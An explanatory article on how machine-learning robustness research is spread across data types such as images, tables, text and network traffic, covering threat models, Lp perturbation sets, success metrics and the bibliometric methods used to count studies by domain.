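# Uneven coverage of application domains in machine-learning robustness research

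## What robustness and domain mean in this research

A machine-learning model learns patterns from a collection of examples, its training data, and uses them to make predictions about new inputs. Robustness research studies whether those predictions stay accurate when the inputs change, because somebody has altered them to cause an error, because they contain noise or mistakes, or because the model now works in conditions unlike those of its training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004 and an effective method for fooling neural networks to 2013. That method uses the model's gradients (how its output responds to each part of the input) to compute a small but damaging change. Since then researchers have worked mostly on images and, more recently, on language models, and less on tables, speech and many security systems. Whether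 a result about photographs applies to a bank's credit model depends on exactly what the researchers measured, and the terms for describing that are not fully settled.

### Robustness and its kinds

Calling a model robust tells the reader little unless it is clear what the model is robust against. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation: one thing (usually the model's accuracy in use) should stay stable, within a stated tolerance, while another (usually the data) changes within a stated range. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, turn this into a working definition. A deployed model is robust if the specified changes to its inputs do not push its performance below the permitted level, which is stricter for a model that supports doctors than for one that filters spam.

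Robustness here means how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs are disturbed, attacked or drawn from changed conditions. The definition has to concern inputs so that images can be compared with tables. Other definitions exist. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers, found the notion ill-defined, and gave its general definition as a model's insensitivity to errors in its own parameters, which is a different property.

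An attacked input, or adversarial example, is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe an image example in which noise invisible to the human eye makes a model label moles as malignant tumours. In a table of loan applications, a model that would refuse an applicant 10,000 euros might approve the loan if the applicant lowers the request to 9,900, although the lender's risk has hardly changed.

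A natural perturbation is an unintended disturbance, such as blur or sensor noise in a photograph. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists the usual image corruptions alongside their counterparts in tables: missing values, scaling errors, inconsistent units and swapped values. For example, an applicant might type a monthly income into the box for annual income.

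Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a model that learned traffic signs in a region where it rarely snows and then receives pictures of the same signs in heavy snow. A lender has the same problem if it trains a model on applications from years of steady employment and keeps using it in a recession. Applicants with the same income and debts then default more often, even though no single application contains an error. The model can also cause the shift itself. Freiesleben and Grote describe a lending model that treated demographic groups fairly at first. After a few months, the more privileged applicants had learned to game it, and marginalised groups were paying higher interest rates.

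Papers draw the boundaries between these kinds of robustness differently. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), authors commonly recognise only two kinds, adversarial and natural, with distribution shift as another name for natural robustness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) places distribution shift under both adversarial and natural robustness, since an attacker can cause a shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates distribution shifts from noisy inputs, but counts declining image quality as a shift.

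The three-way split is still useful because testers measure the kinds differently. An adversarial example or a naturally perturbed input normally has an original, so a tester can compare the model's answers on the pair. Under distribution shift there is usually no original, so the tester compares the model's accuracy on two collections of data. Snow on a traffic sign is a perturbation if software adds it to an existing photograph, and a distribution shift if it appears in a set of photographs taken in winter.

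### Threat models and perturbation sets

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state one even when they have no real attacker in mind, arguing that without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless, just as a lender worries about bad risks that the model approves. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST also mentions an intermediate case, where the attacker knows which features a system extracts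 from the raw data, an assumption that matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

The last part, what the attacker can change, differs most between images and tables. In image research, the attacker can commonly change every pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors of network attacks on a public dataset with 82 columns. It treats 42 of the columns as within the attacker's control, including the number and length of the packets the attacker sends. It never modifies the other 40, which include all statistics about the traffic coming back.

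Attack results from different threat models are therefore not comparable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attacks with different objectives, and it applies equally across domains. If attacks succeed 80% of the time against an image classifier and 40% of the time against a credit model, the credit model may be more robust, or its attacker may have been able to change only three columns while the image attacker could change 150,000 pixels.

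To compute anything, researchers have to write the attacker's options down as a perturbation set, the collection of all altered versions of an input that the model must handle correctly. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write it as $S(x)$ and describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to $x$. An attack on a classifier $h$ is then a search for the worst member of the set:

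$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(h(x'), y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation set need not involve an attacker. For example, it could contain every rotation of a picture by up to ten degrees.

### The Lp distances

The common choice for $S(x)$ is every input within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and the usual distances form one family, the Lp distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a vector of changes $v$:

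$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Three members of the Lp family matter in practice. L0 is, by convention, the number of entries that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry.

An applicant's record might have four columns (income, savings, amount requested, and years at the current address), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the original record is (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.10) and the altered version is (0.53, 0.20, 0.76, 0.10), the changes are (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0).

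- L0 = 2, since two entries changed.
- L2 = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = √0.0025 = 0.05.
- L-infinity = 0.04, the larger of the two changes.

With a budget of $\epsilon$ = 0.04, this altered application is inside the L-infinity set but outside the L2 set. The L-infinity set also includes applications in which all four columns change by 0.04, an L2 distance of 0.08. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the distance and the budget.

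Carlini and Wagner justify using these distances for images by citing earlier work suggesting that the distances approximate how different two pictures look to a person, though they add that none does so perfectly. Tabular data has no comparable justification. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 distance is 1, the smallest possible for any change, but the applicant has become a worse risk, so a model that now refuses the loan is right to do so. A small change can also produce a row that could not exist. A yes/no column cannot change by 0.04, for example, and an altered row may break a rule that every real row obeys, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts.

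Researchers have also built perturbation sets from word substitutions or rotations. Wong and Kolter learn the set from data. They take pairs of images, such as one scene photographed under two kinds of lighting, train a generator $g$ to turn one image into the other, and define the set as $\{g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}$, where $z$ is a short code that controls the change. Carlini and colleagues point out that changes to malware may not need to be small, as long as the altered program is still malware.

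Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp sets are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. That is plausible for pictures, where an attacker who can add stickers and graffiti can often make subtle changes too. The inference is much weaker for tables, because the row that causes the failure may be one that nobody could submit. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) altered the columns of network-traffic records without enforcing protocol rules. They interpret the resulting errors as a vulnerability of the model, and are careful not to claim that an attacker could send every such record as real traffic.

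### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Researchers measure the outcome of an attack in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it still classifies correctly under the stated attack or disturbance. The two add up to one whenever they cover the same inputs, because the model gets every input either right or wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that this holds if and only if the attack starts solely from inputs that the model originally classified correctly, but their formulas don't require that restriction. The restriction does keep the model's ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate.

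Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 loan applications correctly. An attack then makes it misclassify 30 of those 90, while the 10 it had already misclassified stay wrong.

| Inputs counted | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 correct ones, for both | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| All 100, for both | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| The 90 for success, all 100 for accuracy | 33.3% | 60% | 93.3% |

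The last row can easily mislead anyone who takes its figures from two different papers. Robust accuracy there equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate, or 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

Some papers use a looser rule, which Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote, and count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's original prediction. When there are only two possible labels, this rule also counts attacks that correct the model's mistakes, such as one that changes a sound applicant's wrongful refusal to an approval.

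Both numbers also depend on how good the attack is. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect models, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. Robust accuracy under one attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under a better one, and the limit is loose where few people have tried to build better attacks.

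### Data types and application areas

"Domain" can refer to a study's data type, which is the form of the input (images, text, audio, tables or graphs), or to its application area, which is what the model is used for (medicine, credit scoring or malware detection). Vision, language and tabular data are domains in the first sense, while security is an application area whose inputs may be tables, programs or text.

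The usual lists of domains mix types of data with areas of application. NIST lists image, text, audio, video, cybersecurity and tabular data as common "data modalities", and notes in a footnote that cybersecurity data may include several modalities. Tocchetti and colleagues list both natural language processing and cybersecurity as "tasks". As a result, the same study can fall under two categories. NIST puts attacks on network intrusion detection under cybersecurity, while Dyrmishi and colleagues count intrusion detection among the applications of tabular models.

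Intrusion detection, which means spotting attacks in computer network traffic, is the hardest case to classify. Monitoring software groups related packets of traffic into a flow and writes one record per flow, with the addresses, duration and number of bytes. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls this data fundamentally tabular because networks record and store it in tables. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), most existing work classifies single flow records.

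*Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) names time series and graphs, alongside tables, as dominant forms of data. Newer models for analysing traffic also use other forms. *Talk Like a Packet* (Mayhoub, Foh and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that turns packet bytes into word-like tokens, another that arranges them as pixels in a greyscale image, and a third that writes them as hexadecimal text. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) combines flow statistics, a sequence of packets and raw bytes as input to a single classifier.

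The workable rule is to record both the data type and the application, taking the data type from what the model receives. The data-type label can still mislead. *A Novel Byte-Level Flow-to-Image Encoding Method for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts each ordinary flow record into a colour image, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6% on one dataset. Under the rule, this is an image model used for intrusion detection. The method stores each continuous feature as a standard four-byte number and packs the bytes into pixels. Raising the leading byte of the number 1.0 by one step out of 255, a change too small to see, turns the number into 4.0. Raising the last byte by one step changes it by about one part in eight million. An L-infinity budget of one step permits both changes. Image attacks will run on such a model without adjustment, but a small change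 to a pixel may no longer be a small change to the feature it encodes, so anyone who wants to reuse a result needs to know the perturbation set as well as the two labels.

Confusingly, "domain" can also mean a source of data, such as one hospital or one country's loan applicants. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) uses the word in this sense when it defines "domain generalisation" as a model's ability to predict well on a different domain from the one it learned from. A model that learns from one hospital's X-rays and works on another's has generalised across domains in this sense, even though the data type is still images and the application area is still medicine.

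## How to count robustness studies by domain

Researchers measure how much robustness research a domain receives by counting papers. Before reading any, they have to decide where to search and which search terms to use, what to count as one item, how to sort the items into domains, and what to compare the totals with. Then they label the papers and check that different people label them the same way. A different decision at any of these steps can change which domain looks neglected.

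Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) described each step of *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* in enough detail to follow. They looked for studies that describe a notion of robustness for a model meant to support medical decisions. They started with 8,585 records, removed duplicates to leave 6,920, and rejected 6,201 based on title and abstract. They added ten from other sources, read the resulting 729 in full, and kept 274. They then split these studies into 526 combinations of medical specialty, model type, data type and robustness concept. Some of their choices cause problems here but were reasonable for them, because they wanted to catalogue the meanings of robustness, not find neglected data types.

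### Search terms and databases

A broad search finds more of the relevant papers but takes more reading. Balendran and colleagues limited the reading by requiring each title to contain a word beginning with "robust", "perturbation" or "nois". They concede that words such as "stability", "reliability" or "vulnerability" might have found other studies.

For a comparison between data types, "adversarial" is a more serious omission. Finlayson and colleagues' 2019 article "Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning", which Balendran and colleagues cite in their introduction, has none of the three word stems in its title, so the database search could not return it. The search would also exclude a paper about missing values in patient records unless its title also contained "robust" or "noise". Because missing values are a typical fault of tables and noise is typical of images, a search for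 "noise" but not "missing" probably favours images. The list of machine-learning terms also includes "computer vision" but no counterpart for language or speech, although general terms such as "deep learning" will catch many of those papers.

The search also returns irrelevant papers, because "robust" is a word of praise as well as a technical term. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* covers 2.4 million abstracts of US-funded health research from 1985 to 2020 and includes "robust" among 139 promotional adjectives. The word's frequency rose almost every year (its correlation with the year was 0.97). Growth in the number of papers that use "robust" may therefore reflect a fashion for the word as much as an increase in robustness research.

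Balendran and colleagues excluded papers that used the word "robust" vaguely, but researchers' choice of terms can still affect the count. Thirty of their studies use omics data (large-scale measurements of biological molecules, such as gene activity). Seven of the 30 have titles that describe a gene or immune "signature" as robust, often meaning that it also worked on a second group of patients. The search would miss studies that run the same test on patient records but call it external validation.

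An easy way to check whether a search favors some domains is to collect, beforehand, some papers from each domain that certainly belong in the count, and see what share of them the search returns. If it returns 90% of the image papers and 50% of the tabular ones, the tabular count will be too low, however carefully anyone codes the results.

The choice of databases can also affect the count by domain. Balendran and colleagues searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, then added the first 200 results from Google Scholar and a manual search of several machine-learning conferences and workshops. Of the 274 studies they kept, 190 came from journals, 81 from conferences and workshops, and one was a preprint. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences and as preprints, so this collection probably overrepresents medical studies.

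The search date was 1 March 2023, before most research on language models in medicine. When Balendran and colleagues searched again in October 2024, they found only two eligible studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Their search terms may partly explain the low number. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, which used a search from January 2025, covers 761 articles, of which 17 appeared before 2023 and 557 in 2024. Safety is a broader subject than robustness, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but these figures suggest that the share of text studies in a 2023 count is out of date.

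### The unit of counting

Counting papers is simple, and papers are usually the only unit with a baseline for comparison. Counting combinations recognizes that a paper which tests both images and tables provides evidence about both, but a few papers with many experiments can dominate the result.

Balendran and colleagues list every study in a supplement, so readers can see the effect of counting combinations instead of studies. Montaha and colleagues (2022) tested one image model on eight medical tasks, and the reviewers assigned the paper to two robustness concepts, so it counts as 16 combinations. Waseem and colleagues (2019) applied three kinds of model to omics data from three specialties, and the reviewers also assigned that paper to two concepts, so it counts as 18. These two papers are less than 1% of the studies but 6.5% of the combinations.

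A recount of the list by study, with a study counted once under each data type it uses, gives a noticeably different picture.

| Data type | Share of 526 combinations | Share of 274 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 167 (31.7%) | 107 (39%) |
| Omics | 105 (20.0%) | 30 (11%) |

The image count is 1.6 times the omics count in the first column and 3.6 times in the second. Omics researchers more often ran several kinds of classifier on several cancers, while image researchers often trained deep networks for a single specialty.

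The paper is the better main unit for judging how much attention a domain gets. A paper that uses two data types can count as half a paper for each, which keeps the total equal to the number of papers. The number of combinations is still worth reporting alongside the number of papers. If removing the five papers with the most combinations changes the order of the domains, the order depends on how a few papers' experiments were designed.

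### Classification

The counts in the healthcare review change most depending on how image-derived features are classified. These features are measurements, such as the size or texture of a tumour, that software computes from a scan before the predictive model receives them. They account for 84 of the 526 combinations. Counting them with images gives 251 combinations (47.7%), while counting them as tables, with omics, gives 189 (35.9%). Clinical data, such as laboratory values and patient histories, are also mostly tables and add another 82.

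| Image-derived features count as | Images | Tables, including omics and clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 251 (47.7%) | 187 (35.6%) |
| Tables | 167 (31.7%) | 271 (51.5%) |

Either images or tables can therefore come first for the same set of studies. If the data type means what the model receives, the second row is correct, because the model receives numbers. But blurring a scan or using a different scanner changes the image, which then changes the measurements, so anyone studying those disturbances needs to know that an image was involved. The coding sheet should have one column for the original data and another for the model's input.

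Smaller borderline cases occur throughout. Fatema and colleagues (2022) classified heart disease from images of paper electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The reviewers coded the data as a physiological signal, but coding by the model's input would probably make this an image study. Catch-all categories can also cause confusion. Balendran and colleagues count 47 combinations under "other" data in their text but 33 in their table, because the text includes 14 multimodal combinations (several data types in one model) that the table lists separately.

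The meaning of robustness needs the same care. Balendran and colleagues found eight concepts, and adding up the figures in their supplement gives the size of each:

| Robustness concept | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | 142 |
| External data and domain shift | 110 |
| Model specification and learning | 81 |
| Feature extraction and selection | 60 |
| Label noise | 57 |
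| Adversarial attacks | 40 |
| Missing data | 21 |
| Imbalanced data | 15 |

Of these, input perturbations, domain shift, attacks and missing data fit the definition of robustness as performance under disturbed, attacked or changed inputs. Together they account for 313 combinations, or 60%. Most of the rest concern training, for example whether accuracy is stable when the developer changes a setting or when some training labels are wrong. The division is imprecise because some studies under feature extraction test whether measurements stay the same when the lighting or contrast of a scan changes.

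How often each concept is studied also varies by data type. Label noise makes up 23% of the combinations for images. Feature extraction and selection makes up 33% for image-derived features and 22% for omics, where researchers often have to pick a few useful measurements out of thousands. Missing data is studied mainly in clinical data, where it makes up 20% of the combinations. Omics studies cover only five of the eight concepts.

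Adversarial attacks have the most uneven coverage of all. Of the 40 combinations that involve them, 36 (90%) concern deep networks on images, three concern ECGs, and one concerns clinical notes, in which the attackers replaced words and medical terms. None of the 271 combinations on tables involve adversarial attacks. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to the attacks keeping an input looking the same to a person, which suits images and ECGs better than tables.

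The zero should be read with caution, because the search may well have missed a paper that attacked a clinical table. The title search did not include "adversarial", and the reviewers excluded papers that only proposed a new way to create adversarial examples. Even so, a reader who saw only the 51.5% for tables would conclude that medical tables get plenty of robustness research, which these studies do not support for attacks. Counting studies in a grid of data type against kind of robustness is more useful, even if many cells contain few studies.

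### The comparison base and the activity index

A domain's raw share of robustness papers cannot show neglect, because domains differ in size. If 3% of robustness papers deal with speech, that is little if speech makes up a tenth of machine learning and a lot if it makes up a hundredth. The activity index corrects for this by dividing a domain's share of robustness papers by its share of all machine-learning papers:

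$$A_d = \frac{R_d/R}{M_d/M} = \frac{R_d/M_d}{R/M}$$

Here $R_d$ is the number of robustness papers in domain $d$ and $R$ is the number in all domains, while $M_d$ and $M$ are the corresponding counts for all machine-learning papers. The second form compares how often researchers in the domain study robustness with how often machine-learning researchers in general do, and an index of one means the two rates are equal.

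The index comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Todeschini and Baccini (2016), in *Handbook of Bibliometric Indicators*, trace it to Frame, who proposed it in 1977 to measure how far a country specialises in a research field. It has the same structure as an index of trade specialisation that Balassa published in 1965. The robustness version replaces the country with a domain and the research field with robustness.

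All the numbers in the next table are invented.

| Domain | Robustness papers | All machine-learning papers | Raw share of robustness papers | Activity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 4,000 | 60% | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 |
| Tables | 30 | 800 | 3% | 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375 |
| Speech | 30 | 200 | 3% | 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 |
| Everything else | 340 | 5,000 | 34% | 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

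Tabular data and speech have the same raw share of robustness studies, but they differ in how much of their own research is about robustness. The rate is 15% for speech papers, the same as for image papers, and only 3.75% for papers on tabular data.

The index is relative. If every paper belongs to exactly one domain, the average of the indices, weighted by each domain's share of all papers, is one. In the example, 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.08 × 0.375 + 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 1. So if one domain's index is above one, another's must be below one, even if every domain has ample research. An index of 0.375 therefore means that a domain gets less attention than average, which may or may not be too little.

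The index can also change for reasons unrelated to the domain, as Rousseau (2018) points out for countries in *The F-measure for Research Priority*. Suppose that image researchers publish another 1,000 robustness papers. The totals rise to 2,000 and 11,000, and the index for tables falls from 0.375 to 0.21 although research on tables has not changed. The robustness rate for tables, $R_d/M_d$, stays at 3.75%, so anyone who follows a domain over several years should report that rate as well.

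Rousseau's own remedy is the F-measure, which would here be $2R_d/(R+M_d)$. It does not depend on the total for all machine learning, but it suits this purpose badly because a larger domain scores higher at the same robustness rate. Images score 0.24 and speech 0.05, although their robustness rates are equal.

Rousseau and Yang describe another defect in *Reflections on the activity index and related indicators* (2012): an index above one can fall when activity rises. In one of their examples, a country publishes 190 of the 200 papers in a field and has an index of 1.9. If it publishes ten more papers in that field, its index falls to 1.86. This happens only under particular conditions, which the invented image domain does not meet. Ten more robustness papers there would raise its index from 1.5 to 1.51.

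In practice, finding a suitable base is harder. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of publications from 2024, looks promising for medicine. It covers 1,551 articles and reports that 903 (57.0%) used image data and 525 (33.1%) used text. The percentages imply a total of about 1,585, probably because the review counts articles with two data types twice.

Dividing the 39% of robustness studies that use images by this 57.0% gives an index of 0.69, which would suggest that medical images are underrepresented in robustness research. The index is not very reliable, because the robustness studies date from before March 2023, while the articles behind the 57.0% date from 2024, after text had become much more common. Those articles were also limited to ones that a language model had classed as mature, and the 57.0% may count image-derived features as images.

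The databases have to match as well. Rousseau cites a study of hepatitis research by Sangam and colleagues (2017), in which the activity index depended on whether the publications came from PubMed, Web of Science or a life-sciences subset of Web of Science.

The safest base comes from repeating the search without the robustness words, in the same databases and years, and coding a random sample of the results by the same rules. For the healthcare review, this would mean dropping only the condition on the title. A small domain needs a fairly large sample. If papers on tabular data make up 8% of a sample of 500, their true share could plausibly be between about 5.6% and 10.4%. Dividing a 3% share of robustness papers by those limits gives an index between 0.29 and 0.54. That range is below average, but it is too wide to rank tabular data against another domain at 0.45.

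### Coding and checking agreement

Independent coding by two people is slow, so most teams do it for only part of the material. Two people on Balendran and colleagues' team independently screened 200 of the 6,920 records by title and abstract, and one of them screened the rest. They screened the full texts and extracted the data in the same way, with both people covering the first 50 papers at each step. Other team members checked 15% of the exclusions at both screening stages, and two people each verified the extracted data for 15% of the articles.

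These checks are reasonable for a review of this size, but the article doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed. Checking someone else's answer is also a weaker test than coding the paper independently, since a plausible answer is easy to accept.

In the supplement, the reviewers miscoded Cheng and colleagues' (2021) study of cervical cancer screening as ear, nose and throat medicine, perhaps because "cervical" can also refer to the neck. One error hardly affects a count of 526, but this study is one of only seven combinations in that specialty.

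For the same reason, an overall agreement rate says little about a rare domain. Suppose two people code 100 papers and each marks five as tabular, but only two of those are the same papers. They agree on 94 of the 100, since both marked 92 as something else. Yet of the eight papers that at least one of them called tabular, they agree on two. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for agreement by chance, makes the problem easier to see:

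$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both coders had marked 5% of the papers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.37 is poor. The team should calculate kappa separately for each domain and double-code extra papers from the small domains.

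Language models now make it practical to code every paper more than once. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* used GPT-5 mini to help sort the articles it reviewed by specialty and purpose, and reported the model, the date and the full prompts. The model's codes need the same comparison with human codes, domain by domain, because a systematic error can greatly change the result for a small category. In the invented example, if ten of the robustness papers counted under images were actually about tabular data, correcting the error would raise the index for tables from 0.375 to 0.5 but lower the index for images only from 1.5 to 1.475.

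## What surveys across domains have found

Three surveys compare a wide range of domains, and all three found far more research on computer vision than on any other domain. None measured how much machine-learning research each domain produces overall, so their data give each domain's raw share of robustness research but can't be used to calculate an activity index. Most of the papers they reviewed predate the boom in language models, and later counts cover different material.

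### Vision's lead in the older counts

Tocchetti and colleagues searched four bibliographic databases in July 2022 for papers from the previous ten years. They used 156 queries, each combining "robust" or "robustness" with one of three names for the field, such as "machine learning", and one of 26 other terms, which ranged from "adversarial" and "noise" to "explainability". None of the terms names a type of data, so the queries do not obviously favor research on images.

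The search software may have skewed the sample toward larger fields. It returned at most 200 papers per query from each database, so 156 queries could yield at most 31,200 records per database. The team collected about 31,000 from Google Scholar and 30,800 from Semantic Scholar. Almost every query to those two databases must have hit the limit, so the search engines' rankings determined which papers were included. A ranking that favours much-cited papers also favours fields with many researchers, because more people can cite each paper.

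The team then reduced the records in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Records from all four databases | about 100,000 |
| Without duplicates | 45,400 |
| Within the ten-year period | 35,800 |
| After reading the abstracts | 1,800 |
| Analysed | 560 |
| Summarised | 380 |

Tocchetti and colleagues found far more papers on vision than on other areas, such as natural language processing, whether the subject was attack, defence or something else, but they give no percentage. The journal version of their survey, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024, lists seven papers under robustness for language processing and four under cybersecurity, out of the roughly 370 they report summarising. These counts don't show each domain's share of the research, because some of the same papers also appear under other headings and vision has no heading of its own. The team also found little work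 on natural perturbations in any domain, and the few exceptions were in vision.

Two of the filtering rules could have removed a disproportionate share of papers from smaller domains. Under one of them, the team read abstracts and excluded papers that require expertise in a particular field, such as healthcare. This rule suits a survey of general methods but distorts a comparison of domains, because a paper on credit scoring may require knowledge of lending, whereas one on classifying everyday photographs requires no special knowledge. Only 39% of the studies in the healthcare review described earlier used images, so excluding medical papers probably raised vision's share of the remaining papers.

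The team assigned keywords to papers as they read and, under the other rule, dropped papers whose keywords occurred only once. These keywords included "audio signal" and "event detection". If the 1,800 papers had included one on speech commands, one on birdsong and one on engine noise, each with its own keyword, the team would have dropped all three. They would have kept them if all three had shared the keyword "audio".

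The journal version also describes a citation requirement for preprints: at least 50 if they dated from 2019 or earlier, and at least 15 if they were newer. Papers in small fields have fewer researchers to cite them. Preprints without peer review make up only 4% of the final set, but it is unknown how many this rule excluded, or how many papers the other two rules excluded. The team put its lists of collected and filtered papers online, so readers could work out the effect of these rules. The effect would have to be very large to explain vision's entire lead, because two surveys with different filters found the same order of domains.

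*The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, an April 2021 report from the company Adversa, covers 1,932 arXiv preprints on attacks and defences from 2010 to 2019. By its count, 65% concern vision, 18% analytics, 13% language (including speech recognition), and 4% autonomy, meaning systems that learn to act by trial and error.

Adversa offers research and advice on securing AI systems, so it gains if the threat looks large, and its report calls the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared" for attacks. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate vision's share, though, and it warns customers that less-studied applications may be at greater risk. A bigger problem is that the report's methodology section describes no check on how consistently staff sorted the papers.

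The "analytics" category is also easy to misread as tabular data. Adversa published a separate breakdown by data type without explaining how it relates to the four areas. The grouping below is a reconstruction that matches each area to within about one percentage point.

| Area | Adversa's share | Data types that probably belong to it | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 65% | Images 60.8%, 3D 2.2%, video 1.9% | 64.9% |
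| Analytics | 18% | Records 5.5%, binary files 4.3%, graphs 3.2%, signals 3.0%, traffic 2.1% | 18.1% |
| Language | 13% | Text 10.0%, audio 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Autonomy | 4% | Agents 2.8% | 2.8% |

Records, the type closest to ordinary tables, come to less than a third of analytics. Even adding all the traffic data gives only 7.6%.

Of the papers in the report's review of a decade, 84% date from 2018 (617 papers) or 2019 (1,002), so the shares mostly describe research at the end of the 2010s. The counts leave out natural perturbations, because Adversa excluded papers without a malicious attacker, but they include some attacks that fall outside robustness to altered inputs. About 17% of the attacks counted corrupt a model or its training data, or steal information.

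Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* reported that 65% of the papers focused on vision, but it is unclear whether the figure counts papers or applications. Adversa itself says it grouped the applications under attack, of which it found more than 1,000 cases, so a paper that attacked both a face recogniser and a speech recogniser may count twice.

The most recent of the three surveys comes from *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which presents a tool for rating the risks to a particular machine-learning system. Shapira and colleagues needed success rates for many kinds of attack, so they built a database of published attacks from 2010 onwards. Vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. The number of vision papers rose from 2017 to a peak in 2021. Over that period, there were three times as many papers on vision as on cybersecurity,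 and ten times as many as on language.

The two surveys counted different papers, so the fall from Adversa's 65% to 56% is not evidence that vision lost ground. Shapira and colleagues included only attack papers from a list of high-impact journals and conferences, while Adversa also counted preprints on defences. Shapira's team searched for application domains by name, so domains they didn't name were unlikely to appear. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract the details from each paper, and when they checked 50 of the records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. Errors on that scale are very unlikely to overturn vision's lead, but they could easily change the order of the small domains.

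In their database, around 55% of the attacks on vision and speech were white-box, whereas around 55% of those on language and cybersecurity and 60% of those on networks were black-box. Comparing average success rates across these domains can therefore mislead, because attackers more often knew the model's internals in vision than in network security.

### The size of the literature

All these surveys cover a small part of the research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation. It puts China's share at 27%, which implies a total of about 33,000 articles. The American figures, 6,064 articles and 18%, imply nearly the same total.

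Over those years, output grew by 105% in China and 395% in India but fell by 9% in the United States. The true total is higher because the count excludes articles in Chinese and all other non-English languages. The Observatory does not break down its country figures by data type, so they do not show how much of the research concerns images.

At an average of 5,500 articles a year, Adversa's 1,002 papers for 2019 were probably a minority of that year's work. The 380 papers that Tocchetti and colleagues summarised are roughly 1% of the Observatory's total, although the periods differ. With a sample that small, the rules for choosing papers matter more than their number.

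Researchers could estimate each domain's share without reading all 33,000 papers by drawing 1,000 at random and coding the data type of each. For a domain with a true share of 3%, the estimate would normally fall between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to tell whether tables are closer to 3% or 10% of the literature. This would take less screening than Tocchetti and colleagues did.

### Attack and defence papers by venue

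Even a large literature can be lopsided if it mostly shows how models fail rather than how to protect them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that AI security as a whole has this problem. The evidence comes mainly from 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang labelled the papers they cite by main contribution and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

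The ratio varies widely between the conferences where the cited papers appeared.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| ECCV | Vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Vision | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
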